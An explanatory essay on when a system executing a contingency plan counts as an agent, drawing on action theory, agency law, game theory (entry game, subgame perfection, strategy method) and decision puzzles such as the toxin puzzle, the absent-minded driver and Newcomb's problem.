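# Contingency plans and agency: when a programmed system counts as an agent rather than a mechanism

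## What is a contingency plan, and when does following one count as acting?

A contingency plan is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives an action for every situation that may arise. "If it is raining at eight, take the umbrella; otherwise leave it" is a simple example. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy and computer scientists call it a policy. Both require it to be complete, so a strategy for chess gives a move for each position in which the player might have to move, including positions the game never reaches. The planner chooses the plan, and the executor, which may be a person or a machine, carries it out. Planner and executor may be the same person at different times, as when someone settles the umbrella rule at night and follows it half asleep the next morning. When they are two people, or a person and a machine, it is harder to tell whose action the result is.

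The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, such as a person who can cross a street. A mechanism produces its behaviour without deciding on it, like a typewriter whose bell rings as the carriage nears the margin. Having a contingency plan does not settle whether a system is an agent or a mechanism, because game theorists read a strategy either as a plan the player makes or as a complete description of what the player does, given each thing the player might know. A thermostat that heats below 19 degrees and otherwise stays off has a strategy in the descriptive sense, though nobody thinks it planned anything.

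### One instruction, three executors

A shareholder leaves the instruction "sell if the price falls below 90" and goes on holiday. Written out in full, with p for the price, the plan is: sell if p < 90, hold if p ≥ 90. With two actions and two kinds of situation there were 2² = 4 plans to choose from. The other three were to sell at any price, to hold at any price, and to sell only at 90 or above. Now suppose that the instruction can go to any of three executors:

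- (a) a standing order in the exchange's software, which compares each new price with 90 and releases the sale when the price is lower;
- (b) a clerk, who has orders to follow the instruction, watches the price and enters the sale by hand;
- (c) a trading program, which starts up when the price drops below 90, forecasts the results of selling and of holding, and takes the better.

On Thursday the price touches 89, and the order, the clerk and the program all sell. A buyer could not tell the sales apart, but on another day they might have differed. The order sells at 89 whatever else is going on. The clerk might have waited after hearing that the exchange was posting faulty prices. The program would have held if its forecast had favoured holding, so strictly speaking it follows a different rule from the shareholder's, which happened to give the same result on Thursday.

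Which of them acted? And did the shareholder, who was on a beach, sell anything?

In ordinary speech, the shareholder can truly say "I sold on Thursday" in all three cases. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives institutional examples of the same pattern. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, people say that the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. Not every verb works like this, though. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, imagines that Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and that Smith does so intentionally. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but people may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. "Sell" seems closer to "kill" than to "shoot", because it names a result, a change of owner, without specifying who carried out the steps that led to it. So the shareholder can have sold the shares even if the clerk acted too.

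The standing order looks simpler. In another of Davidson's examples, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing more to do, and her killing of the king just is that movement, described by its effect. By the same reasoning, the shareholder's selling is the leaving of the instruction, described by its effect, and the software has the same role as the poison. The comparison fits the clerk less well, because the instruction took effect through a second person's deliberate act.

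### Who chose the plan, and who could have declined

Two proposals would settle these cases. The first is that the agent is whoever chose the plan. This proposal has no standard source, but people in several fields come close to it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe the usual model in artificial intelligence, in which the programmer determines what counts as the right thing for a machine to do by setting its objective. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, explains that US common law treats a program that makes contracts as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The first proposal would also treat the order and the trading program as instruments, but DeMott's reason is that a program is not a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. Lawyers also use the word "agent" the other way round. They call the clerk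 the agent, and the shareholder, for whom the clerk acts, the principal.

The second proposal, the could-decline test, is that an agent is whatever could have declined to do what it did. The test relies on the notion of an option, a course of action open to a system at a time, whether or not the system takes it. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives two examples. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground and has no option that would prevent it. A hiker at a junction has two options, and will go left or right depending on what she believes and wants. Similarly, game theorists treat a player who has nothing to do at some stage of a game as having exactly one feasible action. By the could-decline test, such a player is not acting at that stage.

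The published view closest to the could-decline test is probably that of Maier (2022), whose *Options and Agency* takes options as basic and explains ability and free will in terms of them. Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, report that for Maier, to have free agency is to have unexercised options. The could-decline test is much more demanding, because it requires unexercised options for agency of any kind, not just free agency. Philosophers who hold that agency needs a two-way power, a power to do something or not to do it in the same circumstances, are closer to the test on this point.

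Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a century ago already settled that the clerk would sell on Thursday, which raises the worry that nobody could ever have declined anything. Compatibilists think that free choice can exist even so. One of them might say that the clerk chose freely because she would have waited had she thought the price was an error. Incompatibilists disagree, and would say that if determinism is true, she had no free choice about the sale. Schwarz grants that in one sense of "can't", determinism implies that people can't do anything except what they actually do. He thinks this is the wrong sense for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which engineers apply to machines whose behaviour they can predict.

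This raises a difficulty for the second proposal. If "could" is read loosely enough that the clerk could have declined even under determinism, the trading program may count as well, since its output also depended on how it rated the alternatives. A reading strict enough to exclude the program may also exclude the clerk. Saying that a system could have declined if it would have behaved differently in different circumstances doesn't help, because the standing order would pass that test too, since it would have held at 91.

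| | Chose the plan? | Could have declined? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Yes | Yes, by leaving another instruction |
| Standing order | No | No |
| Clerk | No | Yes, unless determinism rules it out |
| Trading program | No; a programmer chose its rule | Disputed |

The clerk is the case where the proposals plainly disagree. Under the first, she is one more executor and the sale was the shareholder's act, while under the second she is an agent because she could have ignored the instruction.

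The first verdict has some merit. The clerk did not pick the share, the price or the direction of the trade, and an obedient clerk adds nothing to the plan that the software would not have added. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero finds it unclear whether someone acting under another's authority has the role of agent, of patient (the one to whom things happen), or some mixture, because their own agency is severely constrained but not entirely bypassed. He also distinguishes having the role of agent from being an agent in kind. If somebody grabs your arm and moves it, you are still an agent in kind, but you are not the agent of that movement. One might hope to use this distinction to reconcile the two proposals, taking the first to be about who had the role on Thursday and the second to be about what kind of thing each executor is.

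That does not quite work, because the clerk entered the sale herself, on purpose, without anyone grabbing her arm. The *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American law that Desai and Riedl quote, observes that even an agent with detailed and perfectly clear instructions must still decide what to do when the time comes. It seems better to give up the assumption that a sale can have only one agent. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), an article on how principals and their proxies share responsibility, does not make that assumption. In proxy agency, one party acts through another, and the proxy also exercises genuine agency, with its own intentions and decisions. A defender of the first proposal could reply that the clerk did choose a plan, namely "do what clients ask". But that reply depends on what it takes to choose a plan, and the natural answer, that she could have chosen otherwise,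 is the second proposal again.

### The standard account of action

The standard account, for which Davidson laid the groundwork, differs from both proposals. It explains action by the agent's reasons. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason for the action and argues that it also causes the action. A person is the agent of whatever she does that is intentional under some description. An officer who torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, does not sink the *Bismarck* intentionally, but sinking it is still his act because he meant to sink the ship in front of him. The reasons must also cause the behaviour in the right way. In a case of Davidson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia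 of Philosophy retells, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to be rid of the man hanging from it, but the intention so unnerves him that his hand slips, so he has not performed an action. The clerk easily meets the conditions. She wants to do her job, believes that entering the sale is part of it, and enters the sale because of that.

The first proposal differs from this account in that the reasons that matter are the planner's, not the executor's. The second adds a requirement that the agent had another option. It might also replace the account for machines, if a machine can have options without having beliefs and desires. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, take a different starting point. They count bacteria as minimal agents because bacteria regulate their own exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves alive.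 A bacterium has not chosen a plan, and it is not obvious what it could decline to do.

Whether a program has beliefs and desires is disputed. Many defenders of the standard account think that it does only if it has internal states with the right content. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, avoids the question by considering how an opponent could predict the moves of a chess computer. The opponent could use its physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), or its program, assuming that it works as designed (the design stance). Neither method is workable in practice for a good chess computer, but the opponent can still ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. This is the intentional stance, which explains and predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett's definition requires only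 that ascribing beliefs to the system is useful, not that it really has them. In the running example, the design stance is enough to predict the standing order, whose whole design fits in one line. For the trading program, it may be easier to ask what would make the shareholder the most money. This difference concerns how best to predict the two systems, and leaves open whether either could have declined.

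### Responsibility and moral status

People treat doings and mere happenings differently. A dog that chases you may have some reason to, as Ferrero remarks, but it makes no sense to ask the dog to justify itself, whereas a person who chases you owes you an explanation. Suppose the price of 89 was a fault in the exchange's data and the shareholder lost a lot of money. The clerk has to explain why she did not check. It makes no sense to ask the standing order for an explanation, so the complaint goes to the shareholder or to whoever wrote the software.

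A dispute over a program like the third executor has already reached a Canadian tribunal. Desai and Riedl recount how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a legal person would erode accountability. The first proposal does not support the airline's defence, because the chatbot did not choose its own plan. The second might, if the chatbot could have declined to make the promise, but even then the clerk's case suggests that two parties can be responsible for one act.

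The link to moral status, meaning whether a thing's interests count for its own sake, is looser. Anyone who thinks a being's choices deserve respect has a reason to care whether the trading program makes any. But Shavit and colleagues, in a 2023 OpenAI paper that Desai and Riedl quote, treat how agentic a system is as separate from whether it is conscious or has moral status. Even if the program had a real option to hold on Thursday, switching it off might not wrong it.

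## Can all of an agent's choices be treated as one choice of plan?

Game theorists can analyze a game by replacing all of a player's moves with a single choice of plan, made before play begins. If this replacement always worked, it would support the proposal that the agent is whoever chose the plan, because the executor would have nothing left to decide. The replacement works when the executor is something like the standing order. When the executor can reconsider, it fails for some plans, and a simple game about a firm entering a market shows why.

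### From many moves to one

In the 1944 book that founded game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imagined that each player picks a complete strategy before the game starts, instead of choosing move by move. They argued that this does not restrict anyone's freedom, because a strategy can make each move depend on exactly the information the player would have had at the time. The only extra burden is having to think about situations that may never arise.

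Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Play starts at a single point, each branch is a possible move, and each branching point belongs to the player whose turn it is. Every path ends in payoffs, numbers that measure how much each player values that ending. Players often have to move without knowing where they are in the tree. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny version of poker, in which two players get one card each from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A player who holds the queen can't tell whether her opponent has the jack or the king. The two possibilities are different points in the tree, but they belong to the same information set, a group of points that the player to move can't tell apart. She has to make the same move at every point in the set because she doesn't know which one she is at.

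A strategy therefore gives one action for each information set, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games* explains. The number of plans a player has is the product of the numbers of moves at her information sets. Suppose the shareholder leaves three instructions instead of one: whether to sell or hold if the price falls below 90, whether to take a dividend in cash or in shares, and whether to accept a takeover bid, refuse it or ask for more. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 plans, although the clerk only has to know 7 moves. In Farina's poker game, each player has six information sets with two moves at each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 plans.

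Once every player has a plan, the plans determine how the game goes, apart from chance events such as the deal of the cards. So a whole two-player game fits into a payoff table, also called the normal form. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the payoffs. Each player makes only one choice, however many moves the original game had.

### One player as several agents

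Harold Kuhn, in a 1953 paper on games and information, pictured a player as directing a group of agents, one for each information set, mainly as a way of visualising the game. Reinhard Selten went further in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he introduced the agent normal form, a table in which the agents are separate players. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) describes them as fictitious agents who all have the same payoffs as the player they replace. The shareholder with 12 plans becomes three agents, who have 2, 2 and 3 moves. The table doesn't get any smaller, though. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) points out that if it lists every combination of the agents' moves, its size still grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

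"Agent" is a technical term here. Theorists usually assume that whoever moves at a point in the tree has at least two moves available, so each of Selten's agents has an alternative by construction. Some may still fail the could-decline test, because a theorist can draw the same tree for a person or a thermostat.

Splitting a player into several agents can change the result. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) defines a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, as a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by switching while the others stay put. Suppose a farmer can sow a field in spring and water it in summer. The crop is worth 7 if she does both, and she gets 0 otherwise. As a single planner, she chooses both moves together, so she compares the four plans and chooses to sow and water. If she is instead treated as two agents, one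 for spring and one for summer, they can be in equilibrium with a payoff of 0. This happens when the spring agent doesn't sow and the summer agent wouldn't water, because neither can do better by changing alone.

Selten's remedy was to suppose that every agent occasionally makes each possible move by mistake, and then let the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero. If the field has any chance of being sown by accident, the summer agent does better to water. Given that, the spring agent does better to sow, and the two agents arrive at the farmer's original plan.

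The remedy also raises the question of whether a planner should worry about her own future mistakes. Suppose you can take 1 now, or wait and choose later between 1 and 0. If you trust yourself to choose correctly, you have no reason to prefer either. If there is a small chance ε that you will slip, waiting is worth only 1 − ε, and you should take the 1 now. Under Selten's approach you take it now, because your later self counts as another player who may slip. A rival solution, quasi-perfect equilibrium, has each player allow only for other players' mistakes, so it also permits waiting. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, propose a solution that excludes any strategy that is weakly dominated in either the ordinary table or the agent normal form, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Waiting is weakly dominated in the agent normal form,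 so their solution rules it out.

If the planner has perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she did or learned, she can randomise over whole plans or have her agents randomise separately and get the same chance of each outcome. She could toss a coin in advance between two complete plans, such as "sow and water" and "do neither". Or she could tell the spring agent to toss the coin and the summer agent to water any field that has seeds in it. Either way, the chance of a crop is one half. Kuhn proved that, with perfect recall, any way of randomising over whole plans can be replaced by randomising at each information set, with each path through the tree keeping the same probability. This can fail for players with worse memories, such as the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two junctions he has reached.

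### The entry game

An entrant is deciding whether to open a shop in a town where an incumbent has the market to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight by cutting prices, giving each −1, or yield and share the market, giving each 1. The payoff table lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Fight if they enter | Yield if they enter |
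|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The table has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies that don't involve chance. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent yields. Both get 1, and either would get less by switching. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. The entrant gets 0, which is better than the −1 it would get by entering. The incumbent gets 2 and has no reason to change its plan, since it never has to carry it out.

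The incumbent would therefore most like the entrant to believe in the plan "Fight if they enter". But suppose the incumbent's head office sends this plan to a local manager, and the entrant opens a shop anyway. The manager can fight and get −1 for the firm, or yield and get 1. If she cares about the firm's profits and is free to do either, she will yield. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it enters, and the firm gets 1 instead of 2.

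Selten's subgame perfection captures this reasoning. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game in its own right, such as the part that begins once the entrant has entered. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After entry, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from yielding, so only "yield" is an equilibrium there, which rules out the equilibrium that relies on the threat. The answer is the same if players occasionally make mistakes. If the entrant means to stay out but enters by accident with probability ε, the incumbent earns 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε on average with a plan to fight and 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε with a plan to yield, so yielding is better however small ε is.

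One way to make the threat work is to use an executor that can't back out. Suppose head office installs software that cuts prices as soon as a competitor opens, and nobody can switch it off. The entrant has to know this before deciding, because a secret program wouldn't deter it. It then gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering, so it stays out. In van Damme's description, noncooperative game theory deals with players who can't sign binding agreements. So a theorist who thinks the incumbent can bind itself should add the installation of the software as a move at the top of the tree.

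Another way to make a threat believable is to use an executor who can back out but wouldn't want to. If the manager enjoys a price war so much that fighting is worth 2 to her and yielding only 1, the threat is believable even though she is free to drop it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses something similar in nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement. Paying some of the costs early, or caring about something other than money, can help the plaintiff by making it less attractive to drop the case later.

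Treating an agent's actions as one choice of plan assumes an executor who either can't decline to carry the plan out or wouldn't want to. "Yield if they enter" easily meets this assumption, because the manager would yield anyway. "Fight if they enter" needs special software or an unusual manager. This counts against the proposal that the agent is whoever chose the plan, at least as a general account. The analysis fits both the standing order, which could not have declined, and an obedient clerk, who could have. So even when a plan predicts what an executor does, it doesn't show whether the executor could have declined.

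A defender of the proposal might say that a good planner takes this into account and chooses only plans that the executor will follow. That is good advice, but it partly concedes that the executor's later choice is separate from the choice of plan, because the planner has to work out what the executor would choose when the time comes. Decision theorists find a related gap between the best plan and the best act in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already rewarded or punished a choice that someone has yet to make.

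It is less clear whether real incumbents reason this way. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, finds a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour when the incumbent meets one entrant after another. With twenty entrants and the payoffs above, the incumbent yields in the last town because there is nobody left to deter. Everyone can foresee that, so fighting in the nineteenth town deters nobody either, and the same argument applies to each earlier town. The incumbent therefore yields in every town and earns 20. But if it fought the first three entrants and deterred the other seventeen, it would earn −3 + 34 = 31, and many people would expect a sensible firm to try. Selten thought that explaining human behaviour here required a theory of limited rationality.

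In 1980, Rosenthal objected to starting from equilibrium. He argued that when everyone can see all previous moves, players should treat a game like a one-person decision problem. At every move, they should assign probabilities to everything that could follow and work backwards from the end. An incumbent who thinks that fighting now will probably deter later entrants can then have a good reason to fight. On this view, whoever is moving makes the choice, and a plan is at most a forecast of what that person will do.

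### Does the payoff table leave anything out?

Selten observed that nobody can detect subgame perfection from the ordinary payoff table, and concluded that the table is an inadequate representation of the tree for this purpose. In the entry game, for example, suppose the rules changed so that the incumbent had to choose between fighting and yielding without knowing whether the entrant had entered, and its choice had no effect if the entrant stayed out. The payoff table would be the same as before. But the part of the game after entry would no longer be a subgame, because the incumbent can't tell whether the entrant has entered. The only subgame would be the whole game, so both equilibria would count as subgame perfect, including the one with the threat.

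Other theorists take examples of this kind as a reason to distrust the tree. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain that different people can write the same strategic problem as different trees, and that solutions based on the tree can appear or disappear depending on how it is drawn. They say this looks undesirable from a rationalistic viewpoint. The change to the entry game gives the incumbent less information, but the incumbent's choice matters only if the entrant has entered, so the missing information should not affect what it chooses. It is unclear, then, why the change should make the threat more reasonable.

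Those who prefer the table usually simplify it to the reduced normal form, which merges strategies that have the same effect whatever the other players do. The farmer's plans "don't sow, but water" and "don't sow, and don't water" become "don't sow", leaving her three plans instead of four. Two trees have the same reduced table exactly when a series of supposedly harmless redrawings turns one into the other. The table's supporters can also recover much of what Selten wanted. In the entry game, they can see from the table that fighting is weakly dominated, because yielding is never worse for the incumbent and is better if the entrant enters. Van Damme also proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium, a demanding kind of equilibrium that theorists can find from the table alone, leads to sensible backwards reasoning in every tree with that table.

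Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger then show that the reduced table can still lose information about the tree. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue. If he continues, player 2 can stop or continue. If she continues, player 1 chooses once more and the game ends, so there are four possible endings. Player 1 has four full plans, but the two that stop the game at once share a row, so the reduced table has three rows.

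| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | Ending 1 | Ending 1 |
| Player 1 continues, then stops | Ending 2 | Ending 3 |
| Player 1 continues both times | Ending 2 | Ending 4 |

No tree has this as its full table. A player who decides at two or more points, with at least two moves at each, has at least four plans. Player 1 has three plans and player 2 has two, so each must decide at just one point. If player 1 goes first and there are only four endings, two of his three moves must end the game immediately. Player 2's choice would then make no difference in two rows of the table, but the table has only one such row. If player 2 goes first, one of her two moves must end the game. Player 1's choice would then make no difference in one column, but the table has no such column. Someone who has only the reduced table would therefore need to know how it was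 reduced to work out who moves when.

The result applies only to the reduced table, since the full table comes from a tree by definition. It also depends on the cells listing endings, because if they list payoffs, two different endings with the same payoff can hide the problem. The table's supporters still seem to have a reasonable case if the aim is only to know which plans are worth choosing.

Even the full table leaves out something important about who acts. The entry game has the same table whether the incumbent secretly programs its software before the entrant decides, and nobody at the firm decides anything afterwards, or a manager watches the entrant arrive and then chooses. A planner may be right to rank the two plans the same way in both cases, but the table doesn't show that only in the second case does somebody have an option to decline when the time comes.

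### Experiments with plans and moves

Experimenters can compare the two situations directly. Under the strategy method, which Selten introduced in 1967, a participant states in advance what she will do in each situation, and the experimenter then carries out her instructions. Under the direct-response method, she decides when her turn comes. In the entry game, an incumbent under the strategy method would say how she would respond to entry before learning whether anyone had entered. The strategy method is useful mainly because it reveals choices in situations that seldom occur. If most entrants stay out, the direct-response method yields little information about how incumbents respond to entry. The strategy method also makes the participant a planner, with the experimenter as an executor who can't refuse to carry out the plan.

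If people behave the same way under both methods, that suggests choosing a plan is a good stand-in for choosing moves. In a 2011 survey of such comparisons, Brandts and Charness found that more showed no difference than showed one. This is encouraging for experimenters who want to save time, but it doesn't show that people under the direct method are carrying out a plan they already had. They may well reach the same answer by thinking it through afresh.

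The two methods don't always produce the same choices. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, discusses suggestive evidence cited by Lin and Palfrey from the centipede game, a longer version of the stop-or-continue game above. Participants who chose move by move behaved differently from those who decided in advance at which point to stop, if at all. Battigalli's analysis offers an explanation based on how many alternatives people see, rather than on people changing their minds when their turn comes.

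In his example, player 1 can take a safe 2 or hand the game over to player 2. If player 2 then makes two right moves, player 1 gets 7, and otherwise he gets 0. Suppose player 1 is unsophisticated and assumes that player 2 moves at random. With two moves at each step, the chance of two right moves is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Handing over is worth 7/4 on average, which is less than 2, so he takes the safe option. Now let player 2 choose in a single step among the three reduced plans: "right, then right", "right, then wrong" and "wrong". If she still chooses at random, the chance of success is 1/3. Handing over is now worth 7/3, which is more than 2, so player 1 hands over, even though nobody has changed their mind or had an extra chance to decline. The full table has four plans for player 2, so the chance is 1/4 again, as in the move-by-move version. The usual strategy method has people choose among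 reduced plans, so it can alter behaviour in this way, and the centipede results are therefore weak evidence that people depart from their plans.

People probably do depart from their plans in some cases. Battigalli notes that the strategy method is not valid if participants' preferences change during the game for psychological reasons, or if other participants believe that they do. An incumbent who calmly writes down "yield" in the morning may be so angry when the competitor opens that he would rather lose money than share the market. A competitor who expects this would stay out, even if she had seen his plan.

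## Does whoever carries out the plan decide anything?

An incumbent who writes "yield" in the morning and fights in the afternoon has let his temper change what he wants. A plan can also fail without anyone changing what they want or learning anything new. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives an example in which the planner and the executor are the same person, less than a day apart.

### A later self

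A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check for the intention. You are free to change your mind afterward and not drink it, and by the afternoon you will already have been paid or not.

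The money is very hard to earn, though it sounds easy. Drinking in the afternoon can't affect what the billionaire paid in the morning, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and you can foresee this at midnight. Planning to change your mind later won't work, because then you don't intend to drink. The contract forbids hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, which would help, and using a hypnotist, which might.

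Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that depends on the person's reasons for the act, rather than an order that people can give themselves at will. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Offering a prize for an intention does not produce the intention, just as offering a prize for a belief does not produce the belief.

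The toxin puzzle is some evidence that a later self does more than execute a plan. There would be no puzzle if your midnight self could hand over the plan as the shareholder hands over a standing order. The hypnotist might help by making your afternoon self more like the standing order, and the hitman by giving her a reason of her own to drink. Without them, she will decide for herself whether to drink, and your midnight self knows it. The incumbent's threat in the entry game is weak for the same reason. Kavka came to the toxin puzzle from earlier work on deterrence, where a country may have good reason to intend to retaliate but no reason to do it once deterrence has failed.

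Perhaps a rational person would adopt the best plan available and see it through. She would drink, and end up with a million dollars and a bad day, which is better than nothing. But she would still have to see it through in the afternoon, with the money already in the bank and the vial in her hand. It is hard to describe that as merely executing a plan unless she has lost the ability to reconsider.

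In Kavka's case the reward comes before the unpleasant part, which explains the temptation to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, found a case where the reward comes last and a person can still be tempted to abandon the plan. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He needs the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both he will reach a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. So he can't follow the plan "continue, then exit". If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1.

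He can do better by choosing at random at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

Now suppose he has set off and is at a junction. On this plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so it seems reasonable to give probability 3/5 to being at the first. From there, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From the second junction it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. If he chooses p afresh, he should apparently maximise

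0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

The planned value, p = 2/3, gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed.

If the driver follows this reasoning and always continues with probability 1/3, his average payoff falls to 1 per trip. He would also reach the second junction less often, which changes the 3/5 and calls for another revision. The reasoning calls for no further revision only at p = 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

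Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but that there is no inconsistency. In the bar, the driver controls what he does at both junctions, because one rule covers them. At a junction, he controls only his current action and has to take the rest of his play as fixed, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) summarise the reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. Suppose he takes it as fixed that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, so the probability that he is now at the first junction is 0.6. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first junction (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1) and 1 if he is at the second, so on average it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from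 the plan.

The revised calculation was wrong because it let the driver change his choice at both junctions while he was at only one of them. But behaving differently on the road than at the start isn't always a mistake. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a passenger in a car that has an even chance of turning off at each of two junctions. He can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start he should refuse, since the ticket is worth $25. But if he is offered a ticket at every junction the car reaches, and he can't tell the junctions apart, he gains $5 on average by always accepting. He could have planned this from the start, so accepting on the road doesn't overrule his earlier judgment.

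The reply works because the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. A driver who follows that plan is equally likely to be at either junction, so he should exit, because exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But a driver who exits at every junction must be at the first one, so he should continue. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, observes that no choice is then optimal by the standard that Aumann and colleagues propose for the junction, although one plan is clearly best when he is still in the bar.

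Piccione and Rubinstein think the trouble lies in whether a junction is a point where the driver decides or one where he carries out a strategy he already has. The two readings give the same answer for someone who never forgets anything, because the best plan stays best throughout, but they may give different answers for the absent-minded driver. Piccione and Rubinstein see some appeal in both views of what he controls at the junction and regard neither as universally valid, though they think committing to the plan he made at the bar is obviously the right rule to follow. That is a claim about what he should do at the junction, and it doesn't imply that he has nothing to decide there.

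### A copy

The driver's two selves are linked by bad memory, whereas the link in Newcomb's problem is a prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

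The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The case for taking both is that the $1 million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. As with the toxin, you would like to be the kind of person who does one thing, here taking one box, and then do the other.

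A predictor might be so accurate because it runs a copy of you. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a discussion from a research programme in physics, replaces the person with an automaton and the money with puppies. The automaton can open box A or both boxes. If the predictor expects it to open both, each box holds one puppy, so the automaton gets two. If the predictor expects it to open only A, that box holds three. The predictor simulates the automaton before filling the boxes, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into them. Neither the automaton nor the simulation can tell which one it is, so both must reason alike, and both do best to open only A.

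Updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009, turns this into a general method. An agent that follows it identifies the policy that would have been best from a standpoint that ignores its observations, and does what that policy prescribes, rather than choosing the best act given what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor supplies $1 million if the agent's policy is to take one box and nothing extra if its policy is to take both, so the agent takes one. For the absent-minded driver, Dai's solution is a short program that takes a random input at each junction and returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. The calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction.

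Supporters of the theory sometimes add that a policy makes no decisions once someone has picked it, so the only decision was the picking and the driver on the road is a mere executor. The policy itself indeed decides nothing if it is just a list of situations and actions. But it need not have been picked earlier, in the bar. Dai's program works out the best policy each time it runs, and it runs at the junction. A driver who did the same calculation there would be doing the planner's work. A real agent also can't ignore everything it knows, because then it couldn't calculate which policy is best. It has to choose how much to set aside, much as people choose whose advice to follow, and that choice seems to be left to the executor.

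A more radical attempt to end the dispute over Newcomb's problem starts from cases where both sides agree. Suppose you submit a program to choose for you, and the predictor fills the boxes after reading the code. Everyone would submit a program that takes one box. Now suppose the program plays many rounds, and a signal in each round shows whether the predictor filled the boxes according to the code or at random. Everyone would have the program take one box in the first case and both in the second. Finally, suppose the computers break down, and you have to press the keys your program would have pressed. A checker compares your choices with the code and makes you start again if they differ. Everyone would write the same program as before and then press the keys it specifies.

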